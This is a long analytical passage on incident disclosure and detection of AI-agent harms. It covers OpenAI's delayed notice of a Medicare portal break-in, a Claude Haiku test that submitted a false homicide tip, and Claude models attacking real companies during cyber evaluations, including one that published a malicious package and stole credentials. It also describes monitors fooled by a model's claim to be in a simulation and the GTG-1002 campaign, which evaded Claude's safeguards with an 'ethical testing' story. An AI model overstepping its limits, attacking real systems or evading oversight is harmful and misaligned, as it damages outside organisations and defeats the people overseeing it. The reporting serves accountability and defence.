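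The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon began his appearance before the parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October with an apology. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports a further reason, that staff saw the break-in as a technical matter and so wrote to technical counterparts instead of ministers. Kwon accepted that neither reason was good enough. OpenAI now intends to notify affected organisations even when it has only partial information.

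OpenAI kept the incident to itself for four weeks while it waited for more facts, which also delayed the best available check on its own findings. OpenAI had the agent's transcript, but Services Australia had the server's logs, and only comparing the two could show whether the transcript was complete. That kind of comparison had settled the attribution of the Hugging Face intrusion.

It also emerged at the hearing that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents acted in ways nobody intended, and that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in unintended ways. He said that, the week before the hearing, this system let OpenAI alert the New South Wales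 government to another break-in within 48 hours. That is much faster than 84 days, but it is only one case.

### The invented witness

The model in the Philadelphia case was Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had it "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to the company's 9 October report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. One of these pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the city's police collect information about unsolved killings.

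At 11:27 p.m. local time on 18 July, the model filled in the tip form. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. It asked the police to make contact if this was relevant but left the name and contact fields blank, according to the Russian news site The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. The Ukrainian site izvestia.kiev.ua's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* reports that the police page had not described any suspect. Both sites attribute their accounts to Bloomberg.

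The website marked the tip as spam, for reasons the police have not explained, so it never reached investigators. The police learned of it when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, and then found it in the site's tip records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The filter prevented any harm to the investigation, but it also meant that no detective read the tip and questioned its source.

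Knowingly giving the police false information is an offence in many places. This tip was false, but it is hard to find anyone who knew that while the model was sending it. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), quoting CBS News, gives Anthropic's view that Claude had "only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone. The tip's wording supports this view, since it would suit almost any unsolved case. But a detective who received it would have had no way to know that it was an example.

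Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. According to the company, these instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The false tip did not break the literal wording of any of them. The model didn't need an account, gave no name and paid for nothing, and a few sentences in a text box would not usually count as destructive.

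The prohibitions covered the dangers that someone designing a test for shopping sites and web forms might think of first. But Anthropic chose pages at random and let the model invent its own tasks, so nobody could know in advance whether submitting a form would mean signing up for a newsletter or giving evidence in a murder case. A safer instruction would have let the model read any page but submit forms only on sites Anthropic had approved.

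Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. This describes the false tip poorly, because nothing had blocked the model. It better describes another case in the report, where a model could not use a practice version of a government form, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, but a less persistent model might still send a false tip if its instructions allow it to submit forms.

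The company also ended the automated testing process that had produced the Philadelphia tip and added a validation step for future tests, according to police comments reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026). The Insider reports that it has restricted some of its models' internet access during testing.

### Three break-ins found in a day

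Anthropic found the false police tip at the end of a search that had begun with more serious acts. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests, and the next day it identified three break-ins at three organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs.

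All three break-ins happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside company that supplies such tests. The model had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden string. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In the first case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target in four runs and attacked the real company instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model recognised at some point in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

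In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model collected the company's credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems.

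In the third case, an unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 other targets on the internet. It broke into one company's web application, later concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had detected the activity. PyPI's automatic security checks had caught part of the attack and removed the malicious package, but removing a package does not reveal who made it or what happened on the machines that had already installed it.

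### How a search of stored transcripts works

In the July search, AI agents looked through the runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. The search was quick, but it missed some runs because Anthropic was wrong about which tests had internet access. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with access. They included a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

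According to its 9 September assessment, Anthropic gathered about 481 million transcripts for its next search instead of trying to guess which tests had been connected to the internet. These included training runs, the logs of agents started by other agents, and many tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses or the numerical addresses of public machines, which left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed these for harmful acts. The search found the same four break-ins again and no others of similar or greater severity.

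Finding the known cases again is a useful test of the method, though a fairly easy one, because the people who designed the search already knew what those cases looked like.

In a third round, Anthropic searched for less serious acts and included tests in which it had deliberately given the model internet access. As a result, it found the false tip on 28 September. The first stage of the earlier method would have been little help, because almost every transcript from a test on live websites contains a web address. The reviewing model therefore has to judge which of many ordinary clicks and submissions were unintended.

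Nothing flagged these acts as they happened, partly because the developers had turned the usual monitors off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company runs its released models with cyber classifiers but gives evaluators models with these safeguards reduced. OpenAI's agent in the Medicare case also lacked the usual safeguards. Anthropic has since tested its monitors on the break-ins and concluded that the classifiers on its released model Fable 5 would have blocked the first three.

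Cyber classifiers would probably have missed the false tip even if they had been running, because they look for things like malware and the tip was a polite message in a web form. But people searching stored transcripts can change their question when they learn something new and search the same records again, as Anthropic did three times between July and September.

A search can also tolerate many more false alarms than a live monitor can. The four break-ins took place in seven runs, or about one run in every 69 million transcripts searched. If the reviewing model had wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts it read, it would have produced about 920 false alarms for seven correct ones, a precision of less than 1%. A small team can review 927 transcripts in a few weeks, but a live monitor with the same precision would have interrupted about 920 innocent runs.

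### What a search can miss

A developer can search only the records it has kept. The transcripts Anthropic lists come from its own testing and training, and OpenAI's review covers its tests back to November 2025. Neither search would find an offence committed by a customer whose contract rules out logging, or by someone running an open-weight model on their own hardware. Both searches are also expensive. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 dedicated processors.

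Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no case like OpenAI's. A search that large is some evidence that there was no such case, but Anthropic's July search had also seemed complete until the company came across the January break-in while preparing files for someone else.

The written reasoning in a transcript can mislead the software that reads it. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine a model's reasoning after a run for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors caught the other break-ins but would have missed the one by Mythos 5, because the model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation and they accepted the claim.

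People can make the same mistake as the monitor. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real companies because the models believed the companies were part of the exercise, and it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September it withdrew this explanation and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

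Anthropic changed its mind after replaying the original runs from partway through, sometimes with altered evidence. As in AISI's replays of its own incident, Mythos 5 kept attacking when the edits made it clearer that the environment was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown single outputs from the run without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked far less often when it saw evidence that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had seemed the best behaved in July because it stopped on its own, but when Anthropic restarted it, it continued attacking in most of the runs.

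It took Anthropic one day to find the break-ins and almost seven weeks to reach its current view of why the models broke in, and that view may change again. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins. These terms are broader than those OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research.

Once the developer has told the victim of the act, the victim can answer some questions that no one else can. The police could find out that a filter had stopped the false tip, and Services Australia could check its logs for anyone else who had used the same weakness.

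### How long the delays were

The table gives the dates for each case and for a set of visa applications that Anthropic's models submitted on a live US State Department website.

| Act | Date of the act | Discovery by the developer | Notice to the victim | Time from act to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications | August 2025 (19 forms), May 2026 (1 form) | No date given | 8 October 2026 | About 13 to 14 months for the first 19 |
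| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | By 9 September 2026 | Up to about 8 months |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | April 2026 at the earliest | 24 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | Up to 117 days |
| Break-in at the Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 84 days |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 81 days |

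The dates of the visa applications are the least certain. They come from PJ Media, an opinion site, which attributes them to a State Department official. The applications were incomplete, and the department did not process any of them.

Most of each delay came before the developer knew about the act. OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the Medicare break-in and another 29 to report it. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and another nine to report it. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", but even if Anthropic had called them within an hour of discovering it, 72 days would already have passed. A legal deadline that starts when the developer discovers an act would have shortened the Medicare delay by about a third and the Philadelphia delay by about a ninth.

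The known discovery dates are also much closer together than the acts. The break-ins and the false tip happened between January and July, and the developers found them all between 24 July and 28 September, after the Hugging Face intrusion had prompted them to look. The length of each delay therefore depends largely on when the act took place relative to that intrusion. If Hugging Face had not noticed its intruders, some of these acts might still be unknown.

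Delays this long seem common among the cases that become public. Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that on 30 October the ledger contained 59 incidents that took place between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the first action to public disclosure was 70 days.

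The ledger measures how long it took the public to learn of an incident, which is usually longer than it took the victim. The false tip took 83 days and the Medicare break-in 98, counting to Albanese's remarks on 24 September. Half of the incidents in the ledger took at least 70 days, so neither delay is obviously exceptional. Hugging Face, by contrast, announced the intrusion into its systems five days after the break-in.

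The true median is probably longer than 70 days. Manifold can count only disclosed incidents, so it misses those that nobody has found or admitted. The cut-off date also favours short delays. An incident from September 2026 could be in the ledger on 30 October only if its disclosure took less than 60 days, so every September case in it is faster than the 70-day median. Slower September cases will be added later, if at all. However, the ledger measures delay from the first harmful action, so a company that promptly reports a long series of acts can look slow.

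Manifold also has a commercial interest in the subject, and 59 cases is a small number. But its finding about what disclosures leave out is easier to check than the median, because anyone can read the same public statements. Manifold looked for core details of each agent's setup, such as the model and version, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and the reasoning settings, and found that companies had not fully disclosed 92% of them. Companies fully disclosed the root cause of only 24% of the incidents and gave the exact model and version for only 12%.

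The Philadelphia case shows why these details are useful. Anthropic named the model and described the instructions, including what they did not forbid, so another company that runs agents on live websites can check its own instructions for the same gap. OpenAI's email to Services Australia explained how the agent got in, which the agency needed to know to close the hole. But the email referred only to "an OpenAI model", so another organisation could not tell from it whether it was running the same one.

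## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign: what a model provider can see

In September 2025, people deliberately used Anthropic's Claude to attack about 30 organisations, whereas the agents in the earlier cases did things their operators had not intended. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could read the attackers' instructions and Claude's work, but it took up to two weeks to notice the attackers.

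Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group built a program around Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software. A person entered a target, and the program split the attack into small jobs for separate copies of Claude. Some copies mapped the target's network and looked for weaknesses, while others wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords or searched databases for valuable information. Claude also kept notes so the work could resume after a break or pass to someone else. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most attempts failed, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

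Anthropic estimates from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work of the intrusions. Two examples in the report suggest that people contributed even less, at least in time, with a share of roughly 3 to 5%. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes.

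None of these figures includes the work of building the program. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the operation and said that people did it, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The 80 to 90% figure therefore describes how the group divided the labour once an attack was under way, and is weak evidence of how much skill the group needed to begin.

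People also kept control of the main decisions, including whether to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take. In a shorter post under the same title, Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps four to six such decisions per hacking campaign. For a prosecutor, records of these approvals could be the most valuable evidence in the case, because they bear directly on the mental element.

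### From a flagged exchange to a closed account

A provider first uses software to decide which sessions people should read. The simplest software examines one exchange at a time. A classifier, a program trained on examples of harmful and harmless text, scores each exchange, and the provider blocks or flags those that score above a threshold. Anthropic also uses YARA rules, which are patterns that security teams use to recognise malware. A rule is good at finding code that somebody has seen before, while a classifier is more likely to recognise a new variant. But checking one exchange doesn't show what the same customer did an hour earlier or through another account.

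To find that out, the provider has to compare sessions. A language model can briefly summarize each session, noting the kind of task and the target. Other software then turns the summaries into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar sessions, and uses them to group the sessions. Suppose 40 new accounts ask for scans of the same 30 networks. Each request might pass as routine maintenance, but the overlap would be hard to explain by chance. The provider can also compare network addresses, payment details and hours of use without reading any conversation.

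Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 does not mention clustering. It describes techniques for investigating large attacks spread over many sessions as still in development, so Anthropic may have caught this group with simpler checks.

People then investigate what the software has flagged by reading the sessions, searching for other accounts that share tools or targets, and considering whether the customer could be a legitimate security tester. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to help analyse the enormous amount of data. To avoid counting break-ins that never happened, they also had to check the successes Claude had claimed during the attacks, because it had reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries.

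Once investigators are confident, the provider closes the accounts. Anthropic closed GTG-1002's accounts as it identified them. Closing accounts this way limits the damage but can warn the attackers, who may open new accounts before investigators have found all the old ones. Waiting until the whole network was known would have given Anthropic a fuller picture, but the attacks on other organisations would have continued.

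Closing an attacker's account ends their use of the model but not their access to victims' networks. In this campaign, Claude had created hidden user accounts on victims' systems, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, who could keep using it without Claude. Only the victims could remove this access, so Anthropic notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, informed the authorities and gave technical details to other companies.

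GTG-1002 was one of many cases of cyber misuse. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for such misuse, which its automated safeguards and investigators had found. It summarised the activity on each account, compared the summaries, and concluded that the most dangerous attackers no longer stand out for their technical skill but for orchestration, or how well they organise the model's work. If that is right, checks on single exchanges will become less useful, because a provider can see orchestration only by looking at many exchanges together.

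### What raised the alarm

The fullest account of the detection comes from the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the record of a hearing on 17 December 2025. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath that one of the company's several detection systems, which included classifiers and YARA rules, triggered an immediate human investigation, but he did not say which system it was.

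In its report, Anthropic attributes the detection to the sustained nature of the attack. At the attack's peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic originally wrote "thousands per second" and corrected this the next day.) No person could type several requests per second, but legitimate agents also work at that speed. The pace probably became suspicious only when combined with the content of the requests, since few customers probe other people's networks that fast for days.

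Graham testified that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm, then closed the accounts and notified victims over the next ten days. The response therefore ended at most about 24 days after the first confirmed attack, though the group may have begun earlier without Anthropic finding any trace of it. Services Australia did not hear about the break-in at its Medicare portal for 84 days, partly because OpenAI found that break-in by searching old test records, while Anthropic was watching live customer traffic in 2025.

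Two weeks is a long time to detect an agent that can empty a database in an afternoon. Representative Seth Magaziner asked Graham why it had taken so long. Graham answered that the attackers had hidden the origin of their traffic with a private network, divided the work into parts that looked benign, and told Claude it was carrying out ethical security tests.

Magaziner suggested that a request for help finding weaknesses should raise an immediate flag. Such a rule would have caught GTG-1002, but it would also flag every company that uses Claude to check its own systems, which is one of the main ways Anthropic wants security teams to use it.

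### Why harmless-looking steps are hard to judge

GTG-1002 relied mostly on free, widely available tools that professional security testers also use. A request to scan a network, test a password or list the tables in a database is ordinary if the customer owns the system or has the owner's permission, but otherwise it may be part of a crime. The provider usually cannot check whether the customer is authorized.

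Dividing the work made the attackers harder to detect, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that each of five steps is five times as common among attackers as among other customers. If a provider sees one of these steps, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker rises only to about 1 in 2,000. If it sees all five in the same account, and the steps are independent, the chance rises to about 24%. If an attacker spreads the steps over five accounts, the provider sees only one step in each, and the chance for each account stays at about 1 in 2,000, which is too low to justify an investigation.

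Linking the accounts therefore helps far more than improving the check on any single step. But the 24% is too optimistic, because the steps are not independent. A professional tester may well perform all five for every client, so a provider that sees the complete sequence still can't tell whether the customer is a criminal. It needs other evidence, such as the choice of targets. A small firm might test one bank, but it would have trouble explaining why it was testing foreign ministries and chemical companies in several countries at once.

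The false story about ethical testing persuaded Claude to cooperate, and it could also mislead any monitor that read the session. A model that summarised the session as an "authorised security test" would class the attack as legitimate work. Anthropic encountered the same weakness in 2026, when its new monitors accepted Mythos 5's repeated claim to be in a simulation. A better summary would record the customer's claims separately from the agent's actions, so that an investigator could compare them.

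### Criticism of the report

Many security specialists thought Anthropic had published too little. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own logs. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could already detect them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts the report with one that did include indicators, published a month earlier by the security company Volexity, about another group using AI with suspected links to China.

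Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know how often people had intervened, where the model had failed and which tasks AI had really sped up. She argued that defenders would find it harder to learn from the case without seeing the prompts, code samples and failures.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had chosen not to publish them. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers.

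One reason not to publish what gave the attackers away is that it would help them avoid detection next time. Another is that traces such as network addresses soon go out of date. But private sharing helps only the organisations that receive the information. A hospital or small supplier that did not receive it could not check whether GTG-1002 had been in its systems. Private sharing also leaves Easterly's questions about how often people intervened unanswered, though Anthropic could have answered them without revealing how it detects attacks.

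The lack of published evidence also makes the attribution to China hard to check. Klein pointed to similarities with earlier state-sponsored operations and to targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The usage logs showed that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. Graham added that it stopped for lunch and on Chinese national holidays. A group elsewhere in the same time zones, or one trying to look Chinese, could keep the same timetable, so this is supporting evidence at best. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's judgement.

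Anthropic has since become more open. Its September 2026 threat report includes samples of malicious code and of attackers' prompts, according to a news report carried by WDBO. Easterly had asked for both, among other things, ten months earlier.

### The privacy objection

To find GTG-1002, Anthropic had to run checks on a service that millions of people use lawfully. A provider that examines its customers' sessions for crime is operating a surveillance system, which has the same capabilities even if the provider's intentions are good.

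The best argument for monitoring by the provider is that Anthropic's own model, running on Anthropic's own machines, was carrying out the intrusion in this campaign, whereas a telephone company only transmits what criminals say to each other. The provider is like a locksmith whose employee is opening doors for a customer. It is reasonable to expect the locksmith to ask whose doors they are, particularly if the owners are unlikely to notice. Banks already monitor payments for signs of crime, and most customers accept this as a condition of having an account.

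Sessions with an agent can reveal far more about a person than a bank statement. Because offences are rare, most of the sessions that a provider passes to human reviewers may be innocent. Reviewers will often read the work of security researchers or journalists, whose questions can look much like an offender's. If the provider closes a researcher's account by mistake, the researcher may have no independent body to appeal to.

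A provider can learn a lot about its users without reading their conversations. Anthropic needed only the times of requests to reconstruct the group's working day, including its lunch breaks, and it could do the same for any regular customer. Constitutional limits on searches generally bind governments and not companies, so a provider acting on its own initiative can often examine data that the police would need a warrant to see.

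A system built to find one kind of misuse tends to acquire other uses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of harm, which CyberScoop (2026) lists in full. Most people would probably want a provider to look for some of these, such as fraud and biological misuse. The last area is distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Distillation can give a powerful model to people who remove its safeguards, but it also threatens the provider's business. Customers who accept monitoring to prevent attacks on hospitals have not necessarily agreed to monitoring that protects the provider from competitors.

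Defenders of monitoring can answer some of these objections by proposing narrower monitoring. Software can do the first reading and discard whatever it does not flag, and a provider can require a second person's approval before anyone opens a named customer's sessions. Chan and colleagues propose scaling data collection to the risk of the activity. A provider could apply this by monitoring tool use closely and ordinary conversation lightly, because an agent's commands to somebody else's server can affect outsiders, while a conversation about an illness affects mainly the person who started it. The provider would lose some evidence of intent, since a customer may explain the purpose of an attack in conversation, but it would still see the attack.

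Privacy-preserving aggregation goes further by trying to show staff patterns of use without identifying users. A model summarises each session, leaving out names and other identifying details. The system groups similar summaries, discards any group that contains too few accounts, and shows staff only the size and a description of each remaining group. An analyst might learn that requests to scan hospital networks had tripled in a month, but not who made them. This is useful for understanding how people use a model, spotting a new form of misuse or deciding which safeguard to build next.

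It works less well for catching offenders. Suppose the system shows only groups of at least 50 accounts. An attacker with 20 accounts would either form a group too small to appear or be hidden in a larger group of legitimate testers. Lowering the minimum would reveal more attackers but would also make individuals easier to recognise. To close accounts, the provider must also be able to identify the customers in a group. If the system keeps the link between groups and customers, privacy depends on rules about who may use it, but without that link the provider can only measure misuse and cannot stop the people responsible.

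Aggregation also begins with software reading every session, so it doesn't help customers who object to that. Its main benefit is that fewer employees read private conversations. An investigation like the one into GTG-1002 still has to end with somebody reading identifiable transcripts. At that point, customers are protected if the provider has a good reason for opening the transcripts and records who opened them.

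### Attackers who use other models

Anthropic acknowledged in its report on GTG-1002 that it could see only the use of Claude. Attackers can escape its monitoring by using another company's model, or avoid providers by running an open-weight model themselves.

For this reason Tiffany Saade, a researcher at the technology company Cisco, found the group's choice of Claude puzzling. She told CyberScoop that it would make more sense for a Chinese state group wanting to hack with agents to build something in-house, and speculated that this one had wanted Washington to notice. Graham's simpler explanation was that the group used an American model because American models were the best. He told Congress that Anthropic could detect the attackers because they "had to use our systems", and argued for limits on chip exports to keep it that way. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such limits, but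 provider monitoring does depend on attackers having no good alternative.

Less than a year later, the FBI described attackers who did have one. Its alert of 13 November 2026 concerned ARTEX, a free program in which AI agents find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that a user called Autumn-27 released it on GitHub in July 2026, and that attackers had been using it since at least August. The FBI found that some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. A provider that took a day to notice would be too late to prevent such a break-in.

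ARTEX does the same job as the program GTG-1002 had to build, so later attackers could skip building one, which Klein had called the hardest part. It contains no model but can connect to Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and several others. The FBI analysed copies of ARTEX controlled by attackers and found that they mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. It attributed this to the models' ability, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". GTG-1002 had used the same cover story with Claude, but it had to deceive a model trained to resist and then evade Anthropic's monitors.

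The published accounts describe ARTEX as connecting to outside providers, so they do not support reading the alert as proof that crime has moved to models on attackers' own machines. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open-weight models and run them privately, but it is often easier to pay DeepSeek or another hosting company for access. Such a company has account records and could look for misuse as Anthropic does. If it chooses not to look, or won't share its findings with investigators abroad, the evidence exists but does not reach anyone who would act on it. Governments can do more about this than about attackers who use no provider, for example by pressing hosting companies to monitor or by seeking their records through the courts.

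Reports of the damage also need careful reading. The FBI linked ARTEX to the theft of personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. It also cited an October attack on customers of ConnectWise, whose products include cloud backup. Infosecurity Magazine says this attack gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 further organisations, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) notes that the figure counts attempted sign-ins. News' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) quotes a later FBI statement that supports the more cautious reading.

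The developer of ARTEX withdrew it from GitHub on 8 October, saying it was meant for authorised testing, but other people had already copied it. According to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026), modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition were still circulating in November, when researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the public internet. Nobody knows how many belonged to criminals, and the count misses hidden panels. Anthropic could end GTG-1002's use of Claude by closing its accounts, but no company can shut off a program that thousands of people may have saved.

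Nobody can yet say what share of AI-assisted crime avoids the closely monitored providers. The FBI examined the users of one program, and accounts of its alert give no percentage even for them. Provider reports don't show the share either, because each company counts only the misuse it has caught on its own service. If monitoring drove every serious offender from Claude to other services, Anthropic would report less misuse even if the number of crimes stayed the same, and its lawful customers would still be under surveillance.

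That has not happened so far. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates producing attack code, and breaches by people affiliated with the criminal group ShinyHunters. These cases show that capable attackers still used Claude long after the publicity about GTG-1002, but not how common such misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones.

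Some attackers steal access to commercial models. On the day of the FBI's alert, Amazon published evidence from decoy systems it runs to attract attackers. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that between 3 October and 5 November the decoys recorded agents searching for the digital keys that customers use to pay for AI models. The attackers used each batch of stolen keys to pay for the search for more. IBTimes UK adds that Amazon had only moderate confidence that the agents were running on ARTEX, and could not confirm what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere.

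An attacker who uses a stolen key defeats provider monitoring differently from one who runs an open-weight model. The provider can see the whole session and may recognise the attack, but the account belongs to a customer who is also a victim. Closing the account stops the attacker from using that key, but may also shut down an innocent company's service. To identify the attacker, investigators have to work from the network addresses behind the requests, and GTG-1002 had already learned to hide those.

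Amazon's decoys show that investigators can study an attacker's agents without the provider's help. The FBI likewise learned which models attackers preferred by examining their copies of ARTEX, and Hugging Face learned about its intruders from logs on a machine the intruders had taken over. ARTEX also produces a lot of noisy traffic that can set off a victim's alarms. All of this evidence comes from the attackers' own machines or the systems they attack, so it would still be available if the model were running on private hardware. But investigators have to find the right machine first, and because an intrusion can take less than three hours, they will usually find it after the damage is done.

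## United States v. Coscia: how market records convicted a trader who used a program

In 2015, US prosecutors used the records of two futures exchanges to convict Michael Coscia, a commodities trader whose programs had placed hundreds of thousands of orders that he meant to cancel before they were filled. Every order from every trader on an exchange passes through its machines, whereas a model provider can watch only its own customers and a victim can inspect only its own servers. Financial markets have also policed automated actors for longer than any other field.

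In this practice, called spoofing, a trader places an order to buy or sell while intending to cancel it before anyone can trade on it, usually to move the price. Congress made spoofing a crime in 2010.

### How spoofing moves a price

An exchange's order book lists the prices at which people are offering to buy and sell. Suppose a trader wants to buy 10 futures contracts, which are agreements to buy a commodity at a fixed price on a later date. He offers $10.00, but the lowest asking price is $10.02. To bring the price down, he places three orders to sell 100 contracts each, at $10.01, $10.02 and $10.03.

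| Price | Contracts buyers want | Contracts for sale at first | Contracts for sale after the false orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.03 | | 30 | 130 |
| $10.02 | | 20 | 120 |
| $10.01 | | | 100 |
| $10.00 | 10 (the trader's own order) | | |
| $9.99 | 20 | | |
| $9.98 | 30 | | |

The number of contracts for sale has risen from 50 to 350, while buyers still want only 60. Other traders conclude that the price is about to fall, and one of them sells the trader 10 contracts at $10.00 instead of waiting for $10.02. The trader then cancels his three large sell orders. He can sell his 10 contracts at $10.02 by doing the same thing in reverse, with large false orders to buy.

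The false orders can be filled until the trader cancels them. If somebody bought the 100 contracts on offer at $10.01, the trader would be stuck with a large sale he did not want. He therefore has to cancel within moments, which a program can do far more reliably than a person.

### What Coscia's programs did

Coscia had a programmer, Jeremiah Park, write two programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and used them for about ten weeks from August 2011. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit appeals court opinion that upheld his conviction, describes one round of copper trading that lasted about two-thirds of a second. The software offered to sell five contracts slightly above the market price, then placed large orders to buy at three rising prices just below its asking price. Once the five contracts sold, it offered to buy five and placed orders to sell 184. It bought the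 five contracts for one tick (the smallest possible price change) less than it had sold them for, and cancelled the large orders.

The programs repeated this tens of thousands of times and placed more than 450,000 large orders. At times these orders put up to $50 million at risk. Coscia made $1.4 million.

Most of his victims were also running programs. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined him for his trading on a British exchange, and its *Final Notice* (2013) says that automated traders were the most likely to trade with him and be harmed by it. At least one significant firm left the exchange because of his trading. At the trial, a witness from the trading firm Citadel said the firm had lost $480 to Coscia in 400 milliseconds, and another firm reported losing $10,000 in an hour.

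### How the exchanges' records exposed him

Coscia traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE). ICE identified the pattern with a monitoring tool, and according to the FCA, he stopped using the programs when he learned of the exchange's concerns. The clearest evidence was the difference in outcome between his small orders and his large ones.

| Records | Small orders filled | Large orders filled |
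|---|---|---|
| CME, trial evidence | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| ICE, trial evidence | about 52% | 0.5% |
| ICE, Brent crude oil only, filled completely (FCA) | 44.5% | 0.1% |
| ICE, Brent crude oil only, filled at least in part (FCA) | 63% | 3.5% |

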